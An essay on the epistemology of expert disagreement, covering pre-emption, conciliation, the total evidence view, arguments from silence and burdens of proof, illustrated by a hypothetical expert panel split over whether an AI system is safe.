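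| How often the reader is right about such steps | Her credence in the step after checking it | Her credence after the expert rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 70 percent | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| 90 percent | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 99 percent | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| 99.9 percent | 0.999 | 0.99 |

Only a reader who never made mistakes could ignore the expert. Even a reader who is right 99 percent of the time should lower her credence in the step to 0.12 if three such experts independently reject it. Readers also have to guess which row of the table describes them, because someone who has missed a difficulty may feel that she has followed everything.

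### Giving up your own judgment

If an expert judges a subject better than you do, perhaps you should stop judging it yourself. Pre-emption is the view that an authority's opinion should replace your own reasons rather than be weighed with them. Joseph Raz developed it for political authority, and Linda Zagzebski applied it to belief. Lackey's *Experts and Peer Disagreement* explains it with Zagzebski's example of a driver at a red light. A driver who accepts the law's authority still has other reasons, such as her hurry or the cost of a ticket, but she doesn't use them to decide whether to stop.

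Raz defends pre-emption on grounds of accuracy. Suppose an authority is right about 90 out of 100 yes-or-no questions, you are right about 70, and your mistakes are independent of hers. You disagree on 34 questions, and she is right about 27 of them. If you always follow her, you get 90 right. If you give her opinion some extra weight but still keep your own answer in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, you get only 80 right.

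Zagzebski supports this with experiments in which a light flashes green 75 percent of the time and red the rest, and subjects predict the next flash. Rats always pick green and are right 75 percent of the time. People pick green 75 percent of the time, so they are right about 62.5 percent of the time.

Deference can also protect people from their own biases. Lackey rejects pre-emption, but she sees why it appeals to someone who knows that he is bad at noticing sexist remarks and that his colleague is good at it. If he weighs her opinion against his own, he relies on the same faulty judgment he is trying to correct.

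In 2005, Michael Huemer compared three ways to respond to a controversial question: think it through yourself, believe the experts, or suspend judgment. He argued that an amateur studying the question mostly finds arguments that the experts already know, and has less skill and background for judging them. He concluded that thinking for yourself about such questions is often irresponsible if your aim is to believe what is true. He advised following the experts where they agree and suspending judgment where they don't.

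Lackey's main objection to pre-emption is that authorities sometimes say outrageous things. Suppose a pastor you regard as a moral authority tells you that women are morally inferior to men. If his word replaces your other reasons, you may not use what you know about men and women to reject it. Zagzebski answers that an outrageous claim can show that the speaker is no authority, as when a doctor tells you to take 4,000 pills an hour. Lackey replies that the claim seems outrageous only because you have compared it with other things you know, which is a way of weighing evidence.

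Pre-emption also does not settle whom to believe when authorities contradict each other, as Ana and the forty do. A defender could treat the majority of the field as the authority, but someone would first have to weigh evidence to decide whether it deserves that role.

The accuracy argument doesn't require pre-emption either. Lackey points out that you would do even better if you followed the authority except when you knew that she was wrong. In the example, there are 7 questions that only you get right. If you could recognise 4 of these for certain, you would get 94 right. But if you felt certain in 10 of the disagreements and were right in only 3, your total would fall to 86. Overruling an authority improves your total only if you are right more than half the time when you do it, and a feeling of certainty may not be that reliable.

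Even if you always defer to the authority, keeping your own opinion also helps you judge how confident to be in her answer. When you and she agree, the shared answer is right in 63 of 66 cases, or about 95 percent. When you disagree, she is right in 27 of 34, or 79 percent. If you ignore your own view, you will give the same answers but be 90 percent confident in all of them. That could mislead a regulator, who needs to know how likely a disaster is and not only which answer is more probable.

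### Treating your own opinion as one among many

Conciliation is the view that you should move your opinion towards those of people who disagree with you if you have reason to think them about as reliable as you are. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) defends a version called the equal weight view. On this view, if you regard someone as your peer, you should think the two of you equally likely to be right when you disagree.

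Elga imagines two friends who are equally good at judging horse races. After a close finish, each is confident that a different horse won. Suppose you are one of them, and you can reasonably be 70 percent confident that you are right. Then after 100 such disagreements, you could conclude that your friend had made about 70 of the mistakes and that you were the better judge, without ever learning who won a race. Elga thinks this is absurd, even if you are the better judge, because comparing your verdicts with hers gives you no evidence of it.

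Giving equal weight to two opinions needn't mean averaging them. In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, Christensen imagines being 92 percent confident of something after allowing for his own tendency to make mistakes. He then learns that an equally reliable friend is 91 percent confident of it. He should become more confident, because her answer suggests that he didn't make a mistake this time.

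Christensen also argues that when you judge how much another person's opinion is worth, you should set aside your own reasoning about the disputed question. He calls this principle Independence. Under it, Ana could not use her own conclusion to discount the forty. He warns that without it, even a non-expert could dismiss large numbers of experts in the same way.

Elga accepts that if 99 people you regard as peers have independently reached the opposite answer, your own careful work should get no more than a hundredth of the total weight. This is clearly right for a sum in arithmetic, though it may sound like too little.

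He denies that this forces us to suspend judgment about everything controversial, because we often don't regard our opponents as peers. Two friends with opposite politics may disagree about abortion, and also about related questions such as whether people have souls and whether rights are central to ethics. Each thinks the other is wrong about most of the related questions, so neither expects the other to be equally reliable about abortion. If they set aside the related questions too, they may have no common ground left for judging each other's reliability.

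How far Ana should move toward the forty's opinion therefore depends on how much they disagree about. If they disagree only about whether one set of tests was long enough, the equal weight view requires her to move a great deal. If they also disagree about whether AI systems can deceive their makers and about what a test can ever show, it may require her to move little or not at all. Elga's answer makes the view less extreme, but it also lets two rival camps discount each other's opinions, and it gives the least guidance when the disagreement is most fundamental.

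### Counting the argument as well as the people

In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly (2011) objects that on the equal weight view, the evidence itself stops mattering once people have reacted to it. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.3 in some hypothesis, but two peers misread it, one adopting a credence of 0.7 and the other 0.9. They meet and split the difference at 0.8, which on the equal weight view is now the reasonable credence for both of them. Kelly doubts that two people can make a badly supported belief reasonable just by averaging their credences.

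On his alternative, the total evidence view, what you should believe depends on both the first-order evidence and what people's opinions indicate about that evidence. Neither kind always counts for more. If a friend says your share of a restaurant bill is $450, and the whole bill is less than that, you can dismiss her answer however good her record is.

Kelly's most useful case for the panel is a mathematician who works alone and proves a famous conjecture. Her proof is sound, and she recognises this. She shows it separately to her colleagues, who each examine it carefully and call it unsound. Kelly thinks the mathematician should become less confident, because even someone who has reasoned perfectly can't be certain that she has. But a real proof is such strong evidence that one colleague's rejection shouldn't cancel it. As more colleagues independently reject the proof, their opinions make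 up more of her total evidence, until they outweigh the proof.

That result depends on the critics' independence. Kelly cites the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that most philosophers of his generation trained at Oxford accepted a distinction between two kinds of truth, while most of those trained at Harvard rejected it. Cohen couldn't believe this was an accident. The more the forty critics' views reflect shared training in this way, the more Ana's argument should count. If their errors are so correlated that their rejection carries only about as much weight as that of three independent experts, a very strong argument might remain credible, though it almost certainly would not if forty independent experts rejected it.

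Christensen answers that conciliation describes the right response to one piece of evidence, a peer's opinion, so the original evidence still matters. The two people who settled on 0.8 responded correctly to each other, but they had already misread the original evidence, so their belief is still irrational. Similarly, someone who adds up a bill wrongly and then calculates the tip correctly from that total will still pay the wrong amount.

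He adds that the same fact can be evidence for one person and not for another. Suppose he has a 50 percent chance of having taken a drug that ruins people's algebra without their noticing. He should doubt his answer to an algebra problem, but anyone else who solves the problem can ignore the drug. Similarly, the forty rejections give Ana reason to suspect that her own reasoning has failed. She can't use her own conviction to check that reasoning, or count her verdict as one more expert's opinion the way a bystander can.

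On Kelly's view, how far Ana should give way depends partly on whether her argument is sound, which is what she and the forty disagree about. Kelly accepts that a person who reasons badly may feel just as sure as one who reasons well. He can reply that a theory of what the evidence supports doesn't have to be a set of instructions. But Ana needs instructions, and conciliation is easier for her to follow.

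### Experts as advisers

Lackey's own proposal is to treat experts as advisers. An adviser's testimony is evidence to weigh with everything else you know, and never simply replaces your other reasons. Jurors already treat experts this way. They often hear experts from both sides and must still reach the verdict themselves.

An adviser should also be able to answer questions. In Lackey's example, a competent colleague reads a patient's scans while Matilda, a cancer specialist, is away, and tells her only that the diagnosis is pancreatic cancer. Matilda passes this on to the patient as a fact. The diagnosis is correct, and she may even know that it is, but Lackey thinks she shouldn't assert it as an expert because she couldn't explain or defend it. By that standard, any of the forty who call the system safe because a trusted colleague did may be right, but, like Matilda, they can't advise anyone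 about it.

Like Goldman, Lackey thinks that people who can't assess what an expert tells them can still weigh evidence about the expert's reliability. If that evidence is strong enough for them to accept everything the expert says, Lackey's advice and Zagzebski's lead to the same belief. The two differ when new evidence arrives, because only someone who has been weighing evidence has a way to take it into account.

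Lackey also thinks that experts are easier to identify if we see them as advisers. Even when we can't tell who is right, we can tell who explains the issue clearly and listens to our concerns. This helps in choosing a hospital's ethics consultant, whose job is largely to help families think. It helps much less with the panel, because a well-coached speaker can explain a mistaken view clearly, and the viewer wants to know whether the system is safe.

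### One against many, and many against one

Lackey (2010), in *What should we do when we disagree?*, sets out two problems for testing any theory of disagreement. In "One against Many", a growing number of independent peers reject your view, and the theory has to explain why you must eventually revise it. In "Many against One", many peers agree with you and one doesn't, and the theory must not give that one person too much weight. On the panel, Ana faces the first problem and each of the forty faces the second.

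People who think you may ignore a peer's dissent have trouble with Ana's problem. If Kelly's mathematician could reasonably leave the first colleague's office as confident as when she entered, she would arrive at the next office just as confident, and could reasonably stay that way even after everyone in the profession had disagreed with her.

Conciliation can give the wrong answer on the other problem. If Ben compares himself only with Ana, he should suspend judgment because there is one peer on each side, even though thirty-nine other panellists agree with him. Elga avoids this by counting all the peers together.

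Lackey argues that how far you should revise a belief depends on how well justified it was. If it was very well justified, what you know about yourself can give you reason to favor your view over a dissenter's. For example, you know that you are sober and paying attention, but you may not know that she is. Drunkenness or inattention could explain her strange answer, but would be an unlikely explanation if forty people gave strange answers.

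The positions apply to the panel as follows, assuming that all 41 regard one another as peers:

| Position | Ana, against forty | Ben, with thirty-nine allies against Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Judge only the argument | May stay confident if she can assess all the arguments fully | Must assess her argument, and his allies don't matter |
| Pre-emption, with the majority as the authority | Must adopt the majority's view | May disregard her |
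| Equal weight | Must give way almost completely if the forty are independent | Should move very little |
| Total evidence | Must give way further as independent critics multiply, but less if her argument is sound | Should move little because of her vote, but possibly a lot because of her argument |
| Lackey's solution | Must give way unless her belief was exceptionally well justified | Should move little if his belief was well justified |

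Judging only the argument fails Ana's test, because even an excellent reader makes some mistakes, and forty independent critics would probably find them. Pre-emption gives plausible answers at 40 to 1, but it would give the same answers at 21 to 20. The total evidence view does best because it accounts for the number of critics, their independence and the quality of the argument, though it gives no formula for combining them.

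### When can one person expect to beat the experts?

In 2017, Gregory Lewis defended a strong form of what he calls epistemic modesty. He argued that if a question has experts, you should generally believe what they believe, even if your own reading of the arguments points the other way. When many people are at least as likely as you to be right, you have no reason to favor an opinion just because it is yours. Lewis distinguishes how an issue looks to you from what you believe all things considered, so you can tell people how the arguments strike you and still rely on the experts when you act.

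Yudkowsky attacks modesty in *Inadequate Equilibria*, a book from the same year. He thinks you should ask whether a field rewards people for being right before you defer to it. You can't expect to predict tomorrow's share prices better than the market does, because any trader who spotted an error could make money by correcting it. But nobody earns a similar profit by correcting a central bank. Yudkowsky concluded from reading economics blogs that the Bank of Japan was making mistakes costing trillions of dollars. The bank's new leaders later adopted policies he favored. He put the real growth that followed at 2.3 percent and took it as confirmation.

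This example is weaker evidence than it seems. One growth figure can't show how Japan's economy would have done under the old policy, and one success that Yudkowsky picked from his own past can't show how often he is right. He also got the idea from people who wrote about economics, so he was choosing between informed opinions, which is easier than out-thinking everyone.

A more general reply is that cranks also believe the experts have bad incentives. If your judgment about the question is suspect, your judgment about the field may be too. One safeguard, in the spirit of Christensen's principle, is to assess a field's incentives before finding out whether you agree with its conclusions. If someone decides that a profession is corrupt only after it rejects her theory, her judgment is probably unreliable.

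Modesty also has problems. A modest person has to decide who the experts are, and Levy's work on novices suggests that this often takes expertise. She will also share any error that bad incentives have produced in the field. Lewis can answer that deference only needs to do better on average than the alternative, and for most people on most questions it probably does. But a field also needs members who don't defer. If Ana had adopted the majority's view as soon as she learned of it, she might never have developed her argument. On Lewis's account she could still have published it as her own impression, but few people would spend years on an argument they thought was probably wrong.

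In the panel case, resolving the dispute depends partly on what a member would gain or lose by calling the system unsafe. If the forty would have lost their jobs for saying so, even a modest observer should discount their agreement, because they might have said "safe" whatever they believed.

### What a voter, a panellist and a regulator should do

For a voter who can't follow the technical argument, the positions nearly agree. She can't assess Ana's argument, so it can't screen off anyone's authority for her. Under pre-emption, she should adopt the majority's view. On the equal weight view, she should defer to people she considers more reliable than herself, and on Kelly's view, almost all of her evidence consists of other people's opinions. If she treats the panellists as advisers, she can ask them to explain themselves, but she will still depend mostly on their reliability. So she should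 lean towards "safe", unless she has good independent evidence that the field punishes dissent. How far she should lean depends on how independent the forty are.

The advice for a fellow expert is more varied. If she accepts Yudkowsky's view, she should read Ana's argument and the forty experts' reasons, then rely on her own assessment to the extent that she can trust it. Under pre-emption, she has little reason to defer to any single colleague who is no better than she is, though a large majority might still be more reliable. Under conciliation, she should set aside her opinion of Ana's argument and ask how often she would expect to be right in a dispute like this. On Kelly's view, that opinion may count too, if it is a correct response to the evidence. As an adviser in Lackey's sense, she shouldn't tell the public that the system is safe unless she can explain why and answer questions about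 Ana's objection.

A regulator can seek better evidence as well as respond to what she has. To use screening off, she could require the forty to disclose the basis for their verdicts and hire reviewers who can check Ana's argument step by step. Under pre-emption, she would name a panel in advance and adopt its majority verdict. This is simple and hard to manipulate afterwards, but only as good as her choice of panel. A conciliationist regulator would collect each verdict separately and then count them. On the total evidence view, she would need both the reviewers' findings and the separate verdicts. Lackey's model suits her especially well, because she can question all 41 panellists as a court questions witnesses and give little weight to the verdict of anyone who can't explain it.

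## What does it show that nobody has refuted an argument?

A regulator who questions the forty may find that none of them can say what is wrong with Ana's argument. Textbooks warn against treating this as strong evidence that the argument is sound. They call it an argument from ignorance when someone concludes, for instance, that ghosts exist because nobody has proved they don't.

Yet some arguments from ignorance are reasonable, as *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* (Young, Madsen and Yousefi, 2023) shows by comparing two examples. Bertrand Russell imagined a china teapot orbiting the sun, too small for anyone on Earth to detect. Our lack of evidence against the teapot doesn't suggest that it exists, because we would have none either way. But if someone accuses a partner of having an affair and the partner says nothing, the silence is some evidence of an affair, because a faithful partner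 would probably have denied it.

The two cases differ in their likelihood ratios. For Ana's argument, the ratio in favour of danger is:

P(no rebuttal | unsafe) / P(no rebuttal | safe)

For Russell's teapot, the corresponding ratio is 1, so the lack of evidence should change nobody's mind.

### Two calculations

Suppose the regulator starts with odds of 4 to 1 that the system is safe, or a credence of 0.8. That was the highest credence any number of verdicts could support when they all rested on evidence that misleads one time in five.

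First, suppose that many able critics have tried hard to refute Ana's argument. If the system is unsafe, the chance that her argument would still stand might be 0.5. It isn't higher because people often give bad arguments for true conclusions. If the system is safe, the chance that the critics would all have missed its flaw might be 0.1. The argument is then five times as likely to survive if the system is unsafe, so the odds of safety fall from 4 to 1 to 0.8 to 1. The regulator's credence in safety falls from 80 percent to about 44 percent.

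Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 1,000 such systems, 800 are safe, and the argument survives for 80 of them. The other 200 are unsafe, and it survives for 100 of those. So 80 of the 180 systems with a surviving argument are safe.

Now suppose that hardly anyone has tried to refute the argument. It would probably remain unrefuted either way, with a chance of perhaps 0.9 if the system is unsafe and 0.8 if it is safe. The ratio is then only about 1.1, and the regulator's credence in safety falls to about 78 percent. Ana's argument is the same in both calculations and has no rebuttal in either.

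A simple model shows how such figures could depend on the number of critics. Suppose half the arguments for real dangers are sound, and nobody ever refutes a sound one. Each critic who studies an unsound argument has a 20 percent chance of finding the flaw, independently of the others. With one critic, the model gives the figures 0.9 and 0.8, and with ten it gives about 0.55 and 0.11. The middle column of the table shows the result for the regulator.

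| Critics who tried and failed | Credence in safety if critics could find any flaw | Credence in safety if one unsound argument in ten has a flaw that nobody can yet find |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| 40 | 0.001 | 0.42 |

The last column allows for critics who share a blind spot. The ratio then cannot exceed 5.5 (0.55 / 0.1), however many people try to refute the argument. A shared blind spot can therefore make forty failed rebuttals misleading, just as it can with forty votes.

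Physicists face a similar problem when they trust a theory partly because nobody has found an alternative. Before they could test for the Higgs particle, many were confident that something like it existed because they knew of no other way to account for their data. *The No Alternatives Argument* (Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger, 2014) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, a failed search for alternatives makes a theory more probable. But the same failure suggests that the problem is too hard for present science, and it may support that explanation more strongly than it supports the theory. Similarly, the failure to refute Ana could mean that she is right or that the problem is too hard for experts at present.

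### Who tried, and what did they have to gain?

The ratio depends on how long critics have had to respond, as well as how many there are. An argument that has gone unrefuted for ten years has passed a harder test than one published last week. The premises also have to be precise enough for a critic to disprove if they are false. If Ana says that the system gives dangerous instructions to one in fifty people who ask in Finnish, a critic could check this in an afternoon. If she says only that it might behave badly in circumstances nobody has foreseen, her claim is like Russell's teapot, hard to disprove even if it is false.

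Critics' motives for staying silent matter too. Young and colleagues model someone who stays silent because what they would like to say conflicts with what they can honestly say. They asked 325 people to read dialogues in which a politician ignored a question on whether the government's tax policy had worked. Readers tended to infer that the true answer was embarrassing. They inferred this more strongly if the politician was the finance minister, who would know the answer, than if he was a junior member of parliament, and more strongly if the question came up in Parliament, where lying was illegal, than in the street.

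The researchers asked a second group how biased, expert and constrained such politicians were likely to be, and used the answers to predict what the readers would conclude. The predictions accounted for 98 percent of the variation in the average judgments, though there were only eight averages. The experiment shows how people interpret silence but doesn't measure how often they are right.

On this model, the forty experts' silence supports Ana's argument most strongly when they want to refute it, know enough to do so, and would suffer for publishing a bad rebuttal. If nobody checks rebuttals, a critic who wanted a rebuttal could make one up, so silence would more likely mean that nobody had looked for a flaw.

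Social pressure can also make the lack of a refutation weaker evidence for an argument. Joshi argues in *The Epistemic Significance of Social Pressure* that if people have incentives not to share evidence against a claim, we are more likely to be missing some. If researchers shun anyone who criticises a safety warning, the warning may go unrefuted because its critics keep quiet.

The regulator should also consider which arguments on the other side remain unanswered. Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, show that failing to find a good argument for a claim can be evidence against it. But they warn that someone who counts the missing arguments for a claim and ignores the missing arguments against it is usually reasoning selectively. If Ana has had just as long to refute the best argument for safety and has failed, the regulator must count that too. If the two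 failures are equally strong evidence, they cancel out.

### When experts ignore an argument

The forty may not have answered Ana's argument because they thought it was too weak to deserve a reply. Writing about law, Tuzet (2015) distinguishes the absence of evidence from negative evidence, which comes from a test or piece of research. Similarly, an argument that nobody has examined differs from one that critics have examined without finding a flaw.

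Joshi (2025) argues that experts must publicly answer even poor objections. Non-experts can't tell poor objections from good ones, so if experts leave any unanswered, non-experts lose their grounds for trusting them. Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, replies that this requirement would make trust impossible. Non-experts who can't judge an objection can't judge the answer to it either, so a public answer wouldn't reassure them for long.

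Levy thinks we can trust experts without seeing their answers. He adapts an idea from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg, who noticed that we often reject a rumour because, if it were true, we would have heard about it by now. Levy thinks we may likewise dismiss an objection if we have good reason to believe three things:

1. If the objection were worth answering, experts would have answered it.
2. If it were good enough to change expert opinion, it would have done so.
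3. If expert opinion had changed, we would have heard.

The third condition fails for obscure subjects and fine details. If a video says that a Bronze Age volcanic eruption happened several centuries earlier than historians think, I can't assume I would have heard if historians had come to agree. If experts changed their minds about whether superintelligence is safe, it would almost certainly make the news, so Levy's first two conditions matter more for the panel.

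When all three conditions hold, the fact that experts ignored an argument is evidence *against* its conclusion. Suppose experts ignore 60 percent of arguments for imaginary dangers and 30 percent of arguments for real ones. Learning that they ignored Ana's argument would then double the odds of safety from 4:1 to 8:1, a credence of 0.89.

But people who trust unreliable experts can use the same reasoning. Levy admits that dismissing a good objection to bad science may feel no different from dismissing a bad objection to good science. He thinks we have to live with this. A regulator can do better, because she can ask the forty whether they read the argument and what they did next.

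Their silence doesn't show that they accept it either. Goldberg has argued that in conversation we may assume by default that a silent listener agrees. *Silence and Objecting* (2018) criticises this view for ignoring how real conversations work. A junior panellist might say nothing about Ana's argument because her manager has already called it nonsense.

### Counting the argument twice

Both calculations multiplied odds based on the votes by a ratio based on the missing rebuttal. This is correct only if the votes and the missing rebuttal are conditionally independent.

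That may be roughly true if the panel voted before Ana published, and other people then tried to refute her. It isn't true if the forty read her argument, couldn't find a mistake, and still voted "safe" because they thought the test results outweighed it. Their verdicts then already reflect both the argument and their failure to refute it. If the regulator takes odds of 4 to 1 from those verdicts and divides by 5, she counts the argument twice.

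A patient could make the same mistake with an X-ray. A radiologist sees a shadow on it, takes the shadow into account, and tells him that he is 80 percent likely to be healthy. If he then notices the shadow himself and lowers the figure to 44 percent, he counts the shadow twice.

The regulator needn't always leave the odds at 4 to 1, though. If the forty skimmed the argument, or would have voted "safe" regardless, their votes don't reflect its strength and she should still adjust for it. She could ask each panellist for a verdict before and after reading the argument. The first verdicts would show what they thought of the other evidence, and any changes would show how much the argument persuaded people who could assess it. That would be better evidence of its strength than the absence of a published rebuttal.

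### Proofs, tested premises and plausible steps

How much the lack of a refutation shows also depends on the kind of argument. In a mathematical proof, each step has to follow from earlier ones, so a single mistake ruins it and a competent critic knows what to look for. If many mathematicians have checked a proof and found no mistake, it is probably correct. But a proof about a real machine also needs premises connecting the mathematics to the machine, and these may be wrong even if every step is valid.

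Other arguments rest on premises that people have tested. An engineer might argue that a bridge will fail because the lorries crossing it weigh more than its steel can bear. If critics weigh the lorries, test the steel and confirm the figures, they have strong reason to close the bridge, although the engineer may have overlooked something else that supports it.

Many arguments about the future are instead chains of plausible steps. Suppose someone predicts that a new bypass will empty a town's high street. They argue that drivers will use the bypass, so fewer people will stop in the town. The shops will then lose customers and close, and nobody will open new ones. Critics may be unable to refute any of these steps, because each is only a claim that something will probably happen.

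Even if nobody has refuted any step of an argument, the argument can still be more likely than not to fail somewhere. If it has five independent steps, each with a probability of 0.8, the probability that all five hold is 0.8^5, or about 0.33. With ten such steps, it is about 0.11.

Multiplying can also give much too low a figure. As with Ben's and Carla's verdicts, we need the probability of each step *given the earlier ones*. Suppose all five steps depend on whether most of the town's traffic is just passing through, which has a probability of 0.8. Each step has a probability of 0.97 if it is and 0.12 if it isn't. Each step still has an overall probability of 0.8, but the probability that all five happen is now about 0.69, more than twice the earlier figure.

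The high street could also empty for a different reason. If the steps are independent, the chain fails with a probability of 0.67. Suppose that when it does, online shopping still has a 20 percent chance of closing the shops. The conclusion then has a probability of 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.2, or about 0.46. The probability of the whole chain is therefore only a minimum for the probability of its conclusion. A critic who refutes one step has refuted that argument, but may not have made the conclusion much less likely.

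These errors make it easy to dismiss a warning unfairly. Anyone can split five steps into fifteen, give each a modest probability, and multiply them to get a tiny number. Supporters of a warning can make the opposite mistake if they judge each step persuasive and never multiply the probabilities.

### Arguments that would persuade you either way

Some people think we should often refuse to accept an argument even if we can't find anything wrong with it. The blogger Scott Alexander called this attitude "epistemic learned helplessness" in a 2013 essay, which he later republished as Slate Star Codex's *[REPOST] Epistemic Learned Helplessness*.

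When he was young, Alexander read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory, and found it obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed so devastating that he couldn't understand how he had believed the book. The replies to the rebuttals then convinced him too, and he went back and forth like this for several more rounds. He finally broke out of the cycle by reading other cranks, who were nearly as persuasive as Velikovsky but contradicted one another. Since they couldn't all be right, he concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to believe the professors.

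Alexander defends this using Bayes' rule. If false arguments in some field sound just as convincing to you as true ones, finding an argument convincing has a likelihood ratio of 1, and you should keep the credence you started with. He still trusts his own reasoning on most subjects, but thinks most people would do badly if they accepted every argument they couldn't answer, because any clever salesman or politician could then talk them into anything.

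This is good advice for a voter who finds Ana's paper persuasive but has no training in AI. However, a ratio of 1 leaves her credence unchanged. Alexander says he refuses to admit "even the slightest possibility" that such arguments are right, but his reasoning doesn't support going that far. If the voter was 80 percent confident of safety before she read the paper, she should still think there is a 20 percent chance of danger.

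Alexander's experience with Velikovsky also differs from the panel case, because historians had refuted Velikovsky, but Alexander couldn't tell good rebuttals from bad ones. A voter who can't judge arguments can still learn from others that able critics have tried and failed to refute Ana. That fact may have a ratio well above 1 even if the voter's own reaction to the paper has a ratio of 1. But the voter has to trust whoever tells her, since Ana's supporters will deny that any rebuttal succeeded, and the company's supporters may say that several did.

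Alexander himself raises the most serious objection, which is that if everyone adopted this attitude, nobody would discover that a basic belief was wrong. He thinks people who take strange arguments seriously are more likely to become terrorists or believe in quack medicine, but are also the only ones who can correct mistaken basic beliefs. The attitude therefore suits someone outside a field better than someone whose job is to find its mistakes.

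### Rejecting a premise without knowing which

Sceptics argue that we can't know that the external world exists. The philosopher G. E. Moore answered by pointing to his own hands. The Moorean reply is that we can be more certain that an argument's conclusion is false than that all its premises are true. We may then infer that a premise is false, even if we can't say which.

*Moorean Facts and Belief Revision, or Can the Skeptic Win?* (Kelly 2005) takes the term "Moorean fact" from David Lewis, who used it for something we know better than the premises of any philosophical argument against it. Unlike Alexander's attitude, which depends on distrusting your own judgment of arguments, Moore's reply depends on trusting your judgment that the conclusion is false.

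Someone who gives this reply doesn't need a rebuttal, but they do need to doubt at least one premise, and we can calculate how much. Suppose Ana's argument has three premises that together entail that the system is unsafe. If they are 80 percent confident that the system is safe, they must be at least 80 percent confident that at least one premise is false. The probabilities they give to each premise being false must then add up to at least 80 percent, so at least one must be about 27 percent or higher. If they say that each premise is 95 percent likely, they contradict themselves, because the conclusion is then at least 85 percent likely.

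Kelly asks when refusing to accept a seemingly flawless argument is justified and when it is dogmatic. He favours keeping our judgments about particular cases when they conflict with general principles. If a principle implied that you don't know your own name, for example, you would do better to reject the principle.

*Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense* disputes both this preference for particular cases and the Moorean idea that common sense is more plausible than philosophical claims. History gives that challenge some support, since most people once took it as common sense that the ground stands still, and they were wrong to be so sure. In *Skeptics Can Win (But Almost Never Will)*, Pickavance (2011) also argues that Kelly's case against the sceptic fails. He starts from a puzzle that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm called the problem of the criterion. We seem to need a reliable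 method to find out what we know, but we also seem to need to know some things already to find out which methods are reliable.

Even if Moore was right about his hands, the forty can make little use of his reply. Nobody has the long, direct experience of safe superintelligence that Moore had of his hands. A credence of 0.8 is also far from certainty, so even moderately well-supported premises could overturn it. The Moorean reply works best against arguments whose conclusions conflict with almost everything we know, and the prediction that a new machine will be dangerous isn't such a conclusion.

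### Who has to prove what?

People who agree about how strong Ana's argument is may still disagree about whether she must prove that the system is unsafe or the company must prove that it is safe. The 19th-century writer Richard Whately held that an established view stands until someone gives sufficient reason against it. This rule is ambiguous when applied to the panel. The established opinion is that the system is safe, so Ana would have to prove her case. But nobody runs a superintelligence, so the company would be departing from established practice and would have to prove its case.

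Tim Dare and Justine Kingsbury think that uneven burdens of proof are much rarer than people suppose. If we only want to know the truth, whatever raises our credence that a system is safe lowers our credence that it is unsafe by the same amount, so neither side should have to meet a higher standard. Hahn and Oaksford also doubted, in 2007, that this legal notion belongs in ordinary argument. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) answers that courts have long practical experience with burdens of proof, and that a model based partly on theirs can help us judge everyday arguments.

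*Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* explains much of this disagreement by separating two kinds of burden. An attitudinal burden is a requirement to *have* enough evidence for your position. It can be uneven when we have to act and one mistake would be worse than the other. Suppose a man wants to clean his gutters but doesn't know whether a borrowed ladder is safe. He needs good evidence that it is safe before he climbs it, but he can stay on the ground without any evidence that the ladder is unsafe.

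A dialectical burden is a requirement to *give* evidence at some point in a discussion. Unlike an attitudinal burden, it can pass from one person to another. If a recruit tells his drill sergeant that he is in pain, and the sergeant doesn't believe him, the recruit may have to give a reason. Once he points out that a girder fell on him, the burden passes to the sergeant. Bodlović (2020) similarly describes the burden of proof, in its broad sense, as an obligation to support your position once someone challenges it.

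Now that Ana has published her argument, it is arguably up to the forty experts to answer it. Levy would add that experts owe a reply only to challenges worth answering. But even if they owe her one, that doesn't settle how likely the system is to be safe. If they have been too busy to reply, they may have neglected a duty and still be more likely than Ana to be right.

The law can also assign a burden without requiring anyone to hold a particular belief. Tuzet points out that when evidence is missing, a court may infer what is plausibly true or apply a presumption about what it should *take* as true. A legislature could require a regulator to treat the system as unsafe until the company had answered Ana, even if the regulator thought it was probably safe.

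## How often does one person with a good argument turn out to be right?

A law that treated the system as unsafe until someone answered Ana's argument would be easier to defend if people in her position were usually right. Her supporters can name scientists who stood almost alone and turned out to be right, and the company can name others who were wrong. We can't tell from such lists how often each happens, but we can learn from the disputes what a lone expert's argument may lack at first and what eventually changes other experts' minds.

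### Three dissenters who won

In 1912 Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed that the continents had once been joined and had drifted apart. The coasts of Africa and South America fit together, and geologists had found the same fossils and rock formations on both sides of the Atlantic. Many geologists thought instead that animals had crossed on land bridges that later sank. Wegener suggested that forces from the Earth's rotation and the tides moved the continents, but the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that these forces were far too weak.

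Jeffreys was right about the forces, but the continents had moved anyway. In the 1950s and 1960s, researchers surveying the ocean floor found stripes of rock magnetised in alternating directions, with matching patterns on either side of the mid-ocean ridges. New rock had evidently formed at the ridges and spread outwards. By the end of the 1960s most geologists accepted that continents move, more than 50 years after Wegener's proposal and nearly 40 years after his death.

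Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, noticed curved bacteria in stomach samples in 1979. He and a younger doctor, Barry Marshall, came to think the bacteria caused stomach ulcers, which most doctors blamed on acid and stress. By 1984 they had reported that nearly all the ulcer patients they examined carried the bacteria. But the bacteria might have settled in stomachs that were already damaged. Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria that year and developed an inflamed stomach, though not an ulcer.

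Treating patients gave better evidence. In a 100-patient trial that Marshall and colleagues published in 1988, ulcers returned within a year in 84 percent of the patients who still had the bacteria, but in 21 percent of those who no longer did. Other trials had similar results. In 1994 a panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients, about eleven years after Warren and Marshall first published their observations.

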